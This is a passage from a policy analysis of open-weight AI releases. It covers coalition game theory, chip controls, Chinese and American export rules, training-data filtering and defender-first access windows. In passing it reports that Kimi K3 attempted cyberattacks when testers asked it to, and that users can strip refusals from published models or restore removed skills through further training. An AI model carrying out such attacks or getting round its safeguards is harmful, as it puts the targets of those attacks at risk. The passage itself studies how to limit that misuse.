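| 5 | 50% | 7% |
| 8 | 71% | 17% |
| 9 | 83% | 29% |

If half the developers hold back, the faster defence has an even chance of being ready. The slower defence still fails to be ready about 70% of the time even if nine in ten developers hold back, so a partial coalition can do little against a biological capability unless governments start preparing years before any developer reaches it.

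## Whether such a coalition can form and last

A coalition that includes every capable developer could keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, but members give up benefits by holding back, and outsiders can free ride on their restraint. There is no world government to make a state join or stay, so a coalition of states lasts only if each member believes that staying serves its own interests better than leaving.

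### Self-enforcing agreements

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost but shares the cleaner air with its neighbours. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A simple example shows how small such an agreement can be. Suppose that 20 actors can each publish a dangerous model. An actor that publishes gains 5 units, but each release reduces every actor's payoff, including the publisher's, by 1 unit. Each actor acting alone publishes, because it gains 5 units and loses only 1 from its own release. If all 20 publish, each gains 5 units and loses 20, so everyone is 15 units worse off than if nobody had published.

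If *k* actors hold back together, each gives up 5 units and avoids *k* units of harm. A group of five breaks even, and any larger group gains. The table is based on the assumption that a group holds back whenever it at least breaks even.

| Members holding back | Result for each member | Result for each outsider | Result for a member that leaves | Total for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −15 | – | −300 |
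| 5 | −15 | −10 | −15 | −225 |
| 6 | −14 | −9 | −10 | −210 |
| 10 | −10 | −5 | −6 | −150 |
| 20 | 0 | – | +4 | 0 |

Only a group of five is stable, so five actors hold back and the other 15 free ride. If one of the five leaves, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the remaining four, who then publish too, so the one that left gains nothing. In a group of six, a member gains 4 units by leaving because the other five still hold back. An outsider that joins the five gives up 5 units and saves only 1.

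The five members are no better or worse off than they would be without an agreement. The outsiders get the entire gain of 75 units, a quarter of the 300 that full restraint would bring.

Barrett found more generally that self-enforcing agreements tend to attract many members only when there is little to gain from them. This holds in the example. If each actor gained 19 units by publishing, the stable group would have 19 members, but full restraint would be worth only 20 units in total. If each actor gained 2 units by publishing, full restraint would be worth 360 units in total, but the stable group would have only two members, whose restraint would be worth 36.

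### When the first release does most of the harm

In the example, each release adds the same amount of harm, as each tonne of a pollutant might. With published weights, the first release may cause nearly all the harm. In that case, if five of the 20 actors held back, they would only delay the harm until one of the other 15 published.

If the first release instead harms every actor by 20 units and later ones do no further harm, an actor that expects everyone else to hold back will also hold back, because publishing would gain it 5 units and lose it 20. An actor that expects somebody else to publish will publish too, because it will lose the 20 units either way and can still gain the 5. Universal restraint and universal release are therefore both stable, depending on what the actors expect of each other.

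Let *g* be the gain from publishing, *h* the actor's own loss from the first release, and *p* the chance that somebody else will publish. An actor holds back if

$$(1-p)\,h > g$$

With *g* at 5 and *h* at 20, it holds back as long as it thinks the chance that another will release is below 75 per cent. If nine others have the capability and decide independently, it has to be about 86 per cent confident that each will hold back. With three others, 63 per cent is enough, so members of a small group can be much more suspicious of each other than members of a large one and still hold back.

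This situation is more hopeful than Barrett's because, as under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free ride by publishing. Measures that only build confidence, such as shared tests and advance notice of releases, can therefore change what actors do without changing anyone's gains or losses.

The hopeful result requires *h* to exceed *g* for every capable actor. An actor that bears a small share of the harm may publish even if it trusts the others to hold back. The gain from publishing may also be larger when the others do hold back. Suppose that ten developers would share 30 units of customers and attention if they all published, or 3 each, but that a lone publisher would get all 30. With *h* at 20, the lone publisher has a net gain of 10 units, so universal restraint collapses even though universal release leaves each developer 17 units worse off. Sustaining restraint in this example requires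 a payment or penalty worth more than 10 units to each developer.

Enforcement also differs from arms control, where inspectors worry about secret violations. Everyone can see when a developer's weights have been published, but by then the release can't be undone, and the developer may claim that thieves leaked them. Threatening to cheat in return, which often deters cheating between long-term partners, works poorly here because a member that published its own dangerous model would harm itself and everyone else without undoing the first release. A credible threat has to involve something the coalition can still withhold, such as trade, chips or future discoveries.

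A coalition that succeeds today may still fail next year, because new developers reach the capability as training gets cheaper, and the coalition has to win over each of them.

### Penalties, payments and shared discoveries

In the example with 20 actors, an outsider is 4 units better off than it would be as the newest member. A penalty of more than 4 units on every actor that publishes would therefore make full membership stable. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, penalized countries outside it by restricting trade with them in those chemicals. Such penalties work best when members control something outsiders need and can impose the penalties without harming themselves too much.

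Members can also pay outsiders to join. A sixth member would save each of the original five 1 unit, so together they could pay it 4.5 units and still gain 0.5. But each of the five could then do better by leaving and letting the others continue, so payments enlarge the coalition only if the paying members can commit to staying.

Commitment is also the main difficulty in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). The paper models a race between a leader and a laggard to build an AI system that would give the winner great advantages. Research brings both smaller benefits along the way, but some discoveries accidentally harm everyone. The leader would like the laggard to stop.

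Cash is a poor way to achieve this. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to keep paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

Stafford and Trager propose that the leader instead share some of its other discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue the dangerous technology. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to continue. Sharing also saves both sides from paying twice for the same research and lets the laggard learn from the leader's mistakes.

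The size of the leader's advantage determines whether the leader and the laggard can agree. When smaller advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded to stay out. When those advances are valuable and winning matters a great deal, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. Under some conditions the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Neither side needs to know everything the other is doing. A leader can hide discoveries from its partner, for example, but usually only if it doesn't sell products based on them.

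Stafford and Trager draw a parallel with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and got help with civilian nuclear energy. They write that about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and nine have done so. They think the civilian help discouraged proliferation in countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, but acknowledge that military alliances did too and that critics blame the help for spreading weapons technology.

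In a similar bargain over open weights, the leader might offer a follower early fixes for its software, medical models or access to chips if the follower tested its own models and withheld dangerous ones. This bargain would be more fragile than the pact in the model, because a follower could break it completely in one day by publishing a dangerous model, perhaps after years of collecting the benefits. A laggard that resumes a race does so gradually, so the leader can respond. The leader would have to ensure that future benefits were always worth more to the follower than a single release, and that nothing it shared helped the follower develop the dangerous capability.

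### Controlling chips instead of recruiting everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at all mental tasks. This aim is much broader than keeping dangerous weights private, but MIRI's answer to the problem of countries that don't join applies to both. It argues that a coalition doesn't have to include every country if it controls the chips that every developer needs.

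Hardly anyone can make those chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in a few plants, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the necessary memory. Besides recruiting capable developers to hold back, a coalition could control the chips so that fewer developers become capable. Outsiders' existing chips would also wear out and become obsolete.

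*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal in detail. The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and supervise those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

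Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Those that stayed out would get no chips, and members could refuse to import AI services from them. These incentives address Barrett's problem by making membership more attractive and free riding less so.

The proposal would stop outsiders from publishing models they could no longer train. It would not remove weights already in circulation, although the largest of those would be expensive to run without new chips.

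A coalition of only some countries is enough only if it can restrain the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt must in effect cover every country, even if some never sign.

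Enforcement could become violent. If sanctions failed, the coalition would launch cyberattacks on a forbidden project and then seize or destroy its hardware. That would be extremely dangerous against a state with nuclear weapons. The precedents MIRI cites are mixed, since North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty, built nuclear weapons and kept them despite severe sanctions. MIRI also accepts that if states doubted the coalition could stop a project, they might abandon the agreement and race. A member could also withdraw. It would have 12 months to help dismantle its large computer clusters, but it would have little reason to cooperate if it intended to race.

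Many countries would also question the coalition's right to decide for them. Its executive council would start with only the United States and China, which could add other members as they saw fit. The rules would make it illegal for people in member countries to fund, teach or publish forbidden research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. A country that had never agreed to the rules could still lose access to chips. Supporters can answer that a dangerous release would also affect people who had never agreed to it. That argument justifies some collective rule, but not necessarily one written by the United States and China.

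Better algorithms would make limits on chips less effective over time. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to achieve the same result, then after three years a permitted run could achieve what once took 27 times as much. The coalition could lower its limits, but then it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. This may be optimistic, because Epoch AI found that models that run on a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year, although companies with far more chips trained those models.

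MIRI concedes that governments don't yet have the will for such an agreement. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) identifies wartime alliances between rivals as the closest parallels, such as the one between China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Those alliances lasted only as long as the threat. The parallel also applies only if both sides see the danger as urgent. Washington and Beijing seem more likely to agree on that if the danger is an engineered epidemic than if it is a model that hacks into companies.

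### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. China's developers publish most of the strongest open models, so barring them from doing so would remove most of the present supply.

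*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an article by the international law firm Akin, lists the criteria for the export controls that Chinese ministries have proposed. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten in certain abilities. AI tools that find software flaws would also need a licence if they performed above a set level. The ministries proposed a complete ban on exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data" and AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or government systems.

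The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it left the country. The table combines Akin's account with an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They use it through an app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| They run a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls |
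| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A foreign customer receives the weights | Licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for everyone | Licence, possibly automatic |
| They download weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

A ministry spokesperson said that developers would receive automatic licences almost as soon as they applied, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If officials keep that promise, the draft will hardly limit the open release of restricted models. An analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the promise would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

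The automatic route covers only restricted technologies, so the outright bans could have more effect. A developer could not openly release a system that met the definition of malicious-code technology. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code. Lawyers at Jincheng Tongda & Neal expect that officials may look at whether a system is designed mainly for a sensitive use. Under that test, many capable general models would fall outside the ban.

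Some of the package is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any of the listed technologies. ITHome, citing an account run by China's state broadcaster, reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Registration has therefore not stopped major releases, though the government now learns in advance what companies intend to export.

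No reports of a final list had appeared by early December. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal.

Companies had become more cautious in the meantime. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported in mid-November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive skills, and that Alibaba had kept the weights of its new flagship private. The draft may have encouraged these changes, but it can't fully explain them. Moonshot published its model less than three weeks after the announcement, so it had probably chosen the training data much earlier. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to close its flagship.

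The October draft matters more as a sign of what Beijing could do. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads it as a reminder that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models when it chooses. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing, and had evidently not judged the risk of the releases so far unacceptable (in the terms used above, *h* was still too small). He thought that dissidents' use of open models was unlikely to change its mind, since China's internet is so closely monitored, but that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

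### Restraint for the sake of advantage

A state may also withhold a model to stay ahead of its rivals. At first, this protects the public as much as withholding it for safety would, but the state has no reason to continue once its rivals have something better, even if criminals could still use the model.

Several features of the Chinese draft suggest this motive. The top-ten criterion measures a model's rank, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, since a model in fifteenth place can still help someone hack a hospital. The Commerce Ministry said in published answers that officials will remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced, and the package also covers methods for making solar panels. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese experts said one purpose was to prevent the outflow of core technologies.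 The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) quotes an analyst at Georgetown University who sees a wider pattern of controlling technologies in which Chinese companies play a key role.

The treatment of open release is even stranger if the aim is to prevent misuse. A developer would need an ordinary licence to send its weights to one foreign bank, but could get an automatic licence to publish them for anyone, including criminals. This makes sense as industrial policy, because open release wins users and influence for Chinese technology, while a private transfer might strengthen a particular competitor.

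Concern about misuse is probably genuine too. The ministry justified the ban on malicious-code technology by saying that non-state groups might obtain it. The draft would also ban the export of techniques for making disease-causing microbes more dangerous, which is hard to explain as a way to protect a commercial lead. Both bans target harms that China would share, so they are the parts of the draft most likely to survive a change in China's competitive position.

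### The American rule on remote computing

The United States has restricted the same companies' access to computing power. Chinese developers had been using American chips in other countries' data centres, which earlier export controls did not prevent. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Some data centres that already serve such companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

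The rule doesn't restrict publishing weights, but it may reduce the number of models available to publish. If 750 chips each performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size named in the Chinese draft, would take more than ten years. A run of 10²⁴, the most that MIRI would permit, would take 39 days. The limit therefore hinders training a new flagship model abroad much more than it hinders adapting an existing model, to which it is only a minor obstacle.

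VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November, was already late, and one source expected the US rule to push it into 2027. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than some of their competitors, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips. An analyst told VOA that it would become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

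When followers are slower, a leader acting alone can achieve a longer delay by withholding a capability. But the rule slows harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and it does not prevent an American company from publishing. The US government also rescinded its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights.

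*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are a plausible point, as MIRI assumes in its proposal. But MIRI would offer computing power to countries that joined, while the American rule offers Chinese companies nothing for withholding a dangerous model. Officials will consider licences case by case, so they could in principle favour data centres whose customers test their models and keep dangerous ones private. In return, China could refuse automatic licences to models that failed the same tests. Each government would give up something the other wants, much as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, but neither country's measures mention such an exchange.

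For now the rule may make an agreement harder to reach, because a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese developers publish weights.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have at least started to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's name for AI in general is "super intelligence"), with an exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), a report from Russian state media.

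None of this limits the release of weights. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the arrangements don't restrain AI development and have no verification or enforcement. They are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidents. One example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, which American leaders used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the military information it had promised under a European agreement.

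Confidence between the American and Chinese governments has some value of its own when each one's restraint depends on what it expects the other to do. If testers in both countries used the same methods, they would be less likely to disagree about whether a model was dangerous. A government could also learn through an incident channel that a model published in its own country had done serious harm abroad. For a capability that both governments fear, such as help with making a virus, better information might be nearly enough to sustain restraint. It would do much less to limit the release of hacking capabilities, whose harm may fall mostly on other countries.

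A binding agreement looks distant. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent describes an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from their November meeting mentions it. On the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out an international body with powers like those MIRI proposes.

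### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

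Neither commitment prevents a company from publishing weights. But an auditor might object to a dangerous release, and a company that ignored the objection could face embarrassment or, after an attack, a stronger lawsuit against it. These risks are a small deterrent to publishing. They matter most for Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, which have all published weights, and hardly at all for Anthropic, which keeps its models closed.

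All six are also American. Even if the auditors persuaded all of them to withhold a dangerous capability, the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai would have promised nothing under the accord.

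## Removing dangerous skills before release and giving defenders access first

No agreement stops developers from publishing, but each developer can make its own release less harmful by removing dangerous skills from the model first, or by letting defenders use the model before everyone else.

### Filtering the training data

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes trillions of tokens from books, articles and websites. That knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Training the model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the answers in its weights. Developers can instead filter dangerous documents out of the data before pretraining. If a user then removes the model's refusals, it will answer dangerous questions, but its answers will contain little information about the filtered subject.

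Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering the training data, and compared the results. A quick check flagged documents with suspicious terms, and a slower classifier then judged them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

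Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons without worsening their performance on unrelated tasks. The researchers then imitated a malicious user by training the models further on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods that developers apply after pretraining.

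The filtered models could still use the missing dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore hinders an attacker who already has the right papers less than one who doesn't know what to look for.

The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues write that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. They also cite a study that found a filter ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers publish so little about how they filter that it is hard to tell why one attempt works and another fails.

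Filters also make mistakes, which matter more in a large collection. Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes a million dangerous ones. A filter that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest leaves 10,000 dangerous documents in the collection and removes about 50 million harmless ones. The developer may discover only at the end of an expensive training run that the model learned the skill from the remaining dangerous documents, or that losing the harmless ones made it worse at medicine.

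### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to use filtering to reduce the hacking skills of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The safeguards on its previous model, Kimi K3, were too weak to stop it from attempting cyberattacks when British and American government testers asked it to, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at hacking as its later training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

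Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

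| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and extra attempts might cancel much of the filtering's effect. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the filtered model's score of 81 per cent over three attempts would mean that each attempt had about a 43 per cent chance of success. An attacker who made five attempts would then do better than the unfiltered model did in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but most attackers can make a few more.

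Moonshot filtered late, which may explain part of the modest result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking was already in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The two efforts differed in both subject and timing, so their results don't show that filtering works for biology but fails for hacking.

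According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison matters for attackers who can get around a closed model's safeguards, but for opportunistic attackers, the best existing open model is a better baseline. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model by about 5 points, while the released one is about 5 points behind it. On this test, the filtering kept the release from raising the level of hacking skill that anyone could download.

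All these figures come from Moonshot's own test, and Moonshot chose which rival models to include. But few developers publish scores both with and without a safety measure, and an outside tester can check the released model's score now that the weights are public.

### Why hacking is harder to separate from useful skills

Casper and colleagues conclude from the experiments so far that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It works poorly on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies, such as whether a model is abusive or refuses harmful requests. They leave open whether it works for hacking, because attack and defence overlap so much.

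A model that writes tax software or summarises hospital records needs to know how programs fail, but not how to grow a virus. To repair a program that writes past the end of its memory, the model has to work out which input triggers the fault, which is also an attacker's first step. It can learn to do this from ordinary bug reports, code and textbooks on operating systems, even if the developer deletes every document about hacking. Models can also infer general knowledge from a set of documents that each look harmless, so a filter that checks documents one at a time may miss what a model can learn from them together.

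Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap in biology too, since vaccine researchers need to know a lot of virology. But there are far fewer vaccine researchers than programmers, and most work for institutions that can vouch for them. A developer could publish a filtered model and let those researchers use an unfiltered version on its own servers.

Filtering out hacking skills also weakens one of Moonshot's reasons for publishing. The company says open models help more organisations check their software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at identifying which ones are serious.

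### When safeguards are worth their friction

The earlier comparison of the misuse that refusals prevent with the defensive work they obstruct is part of a fuller condition in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In slightly simplified notation, removable safeguards make an open release better if

$$\frac{\delta m - f\beta y + \Delta b}{\rho} + \Delta L > 0$$

The safeguards deter a share δ of opportunistic misuse, which would otherwise do *m* units of harm a year. They obstruct a share *f* of the defensive work, which would otherwise prevent βy units of harm. Δb is the change in ordinary benefits, usually a small loss because the model refuses some harmless requests. ΔL is the reduction in lasting losses, and ρ is again the discount rate.

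In Commey's illustrative baseline, casual misuse would cause 0.62 units of harm a year (*m*), and safeguards prevent 0.38 units by deterring 62 per cent of it. They also obstruct 13 per cent of defensive work, which loses 0.20 units if that work is worth 1.5, and ordinary users lose another 0.06. The net benefit is about 0.13 units a year, which has a present value of 0.37 at his discount rate of 35 per cent, and smaller lasting losses add 0.14. The safeguards remain worthwhile as long as they deter at least a third of casual misuse, but copies without refusals could bring deterrence below that.

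In the condition, refusals do not reduce the harm from sophisticated adversaries, because Commey assumes that these adversaries will remove the refusals. Filtering can hinder even sophisticated adversaries, since they would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it. If a filter makes a model 10 per cent less useful for both attack and defence, it prevents a tenth of the harm that attackers would have done with the model, but allows a tenth of the harm that defenders would have used it to prevent. Such a filter reduces total harm only if attackers would have done more harm with the skill than defenders would have prevented with it.

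In the earlier software illustration, a release let attackers do 2 units of harm and defenders prevent 3. The filter would prevent 0.2 units of the attackers' harm but stop defenders from preventing 0.3, so it would do slightly more harm than good. In the biology illustration, attackers did 20 units of harm and defenders again prevented 3, so the filter would prevent 2 units of harm and still lose only 0.3 units of defense. The case for filtering biology data is therefore strong even if the filter is crude. Hacking data is worth filtering if there are many opportunistic attackers or if the filter hinders attackers more than defenders.

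### A game of early access

Early access avoids this problem because it gives the full skill to defenders but not to attackers. Landolt and colleagues model early access as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker.

The laboratory moves first and chooses a window, the number of weeks during which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole 48-week game. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

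The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit up to three flaws. Each week, both attempt one of the steps described earlier, from finding a flaw to shipping a patch or writing an exploit. The attacker can also build an exploit from a shipped patch, and can attack every week once it has a working exploit. Every step except shipping can fail, but a better model makes failure less likely. An attempt to write an exploit succeeds 14 per cent of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 per cent with Claude Mythos Preview. For writing a patch, the figures are 24 and 31 per cent.

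The damage from an attack is proportional to the number of machines still unpatched. About 11 per cent of machines install a patch each week, whichever model the defender has, so full protection takes nine weeks after the patch ships. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find each side's best move. They then compare every possible window and pick the one that is best for the laboratory, which values the defender's welfare but loses 0.05 units for each week of delay.

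Their success rates imply the following average waits for a single flaw, if the previous model is Opus 4.6, the new one is Mythos Preview and the window outlasts the race:

| Who gets the new model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If everyone gets the new model, both sides work faster, but the attacker's average lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. The defender has more steps to complete, and this model improved exploit writing more than patching. The defender is ahead on average only when the attacker is limited to the old model.

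In the full game, too, the capability gap between the two sides matters more than the level they share. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely changed, from 13.8 units to 13.2. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, losses fell to 9.5 units and attack frequency to 0.26. With two flaws to repair, the best early-access window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. It reduced the defender's losses by about 3.5 units compared with a public release, while the laboratory lost 1.2 units from the delay.

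The success rates are uncertain, so Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four changes of model and solved the single-flaw version of the game again for each set. The ranges in the table leave out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the draws.

| Change of model | Draws in which early access was best | Median best window | Attacks averted, compared with public release |
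|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks (8 to 36) | 41% |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks (9 to 25) | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks (2 to 15) | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks (9 to 15) | 23% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Landolt and colleagues got the rates by giving benchmark results to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and asking it to make estimates in the roles of five different security experts. The draws vary those estimates but not the rules of the game, so the 95 per cent is not the probability that early access was right for Mythos Preview. The best window also depends on the set-up. It doubled from 12 weeks to 24 when the number of flaws rose from one to two, and it shrinks as the losses from delay grow.

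Some of the assumptions favour the attacker, who wants only to do damage and loses nothing by attacking. Others favour the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got. The most important assumption is that the attacker can't get the new model, or one like it, until the laboratory publishes. In practice, the window can end well before the laboratory planned if a rival releases a substitute, someone steals the weights, or a defender with early access leaks something.

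The game also suggests ways to help defenders without relying on secrecy. The speed of writing and testing patches affected the defender's losses more than any other skill did. Faster installation also helps, because attackers would have almost no reason to reverse-engineer a patch if 45 per cent of machines installed it each week instead of 11 per cent.

### Whether defenders finish in time

Commey's formula, given earlier, allows for the window ending early because adversaries find a substitute. With a one-year window and his baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders deploying their protection and 0.95 for adversaries finding a substitute (λ), the formula gives defenders a 70 per cent chance of finishing in time. With rates of 0.5 and 4, the chance is 11 per cent. In the baseline case, doubling the defenders' speed would raise the chance to 84 per cent, while doubling the length of the window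 would add only about 2 points.

The formula covers one representative defender, but a country's safety may depend on many. If ten defenders work independently at the baseline rate and the window never closes, each has a 72 per cent chance of beating the adversaries, but the chance that all ten do is only 36 per cent. An attacker who needs just one unprotected target therefore has a better chance than one would infer from the 70 per cent figure.

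Commey's calculation of the best policy illustrates that the length of a defender-first window means little by itself. At his baseline, the best choice is a window of 1.72 years, but this is barely better than publishing immediately with safeguards, and it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. He warns against reading it as a recommendation and would instead tie a window to milestones, such as tested patches, protection for shared open-source components, and help for organisations that could not install patches alone. A developer would then reconsider the window if defenders missed the milestones or a rival published a comparable model.

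The substitutes available to adversaries are also getting cheaper, which may raise λ. In the testing company Vals's simulated break-ins, an attack cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's open model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The head of Vals thought restricting access to closed models might therefore achieve less than their developers expected.

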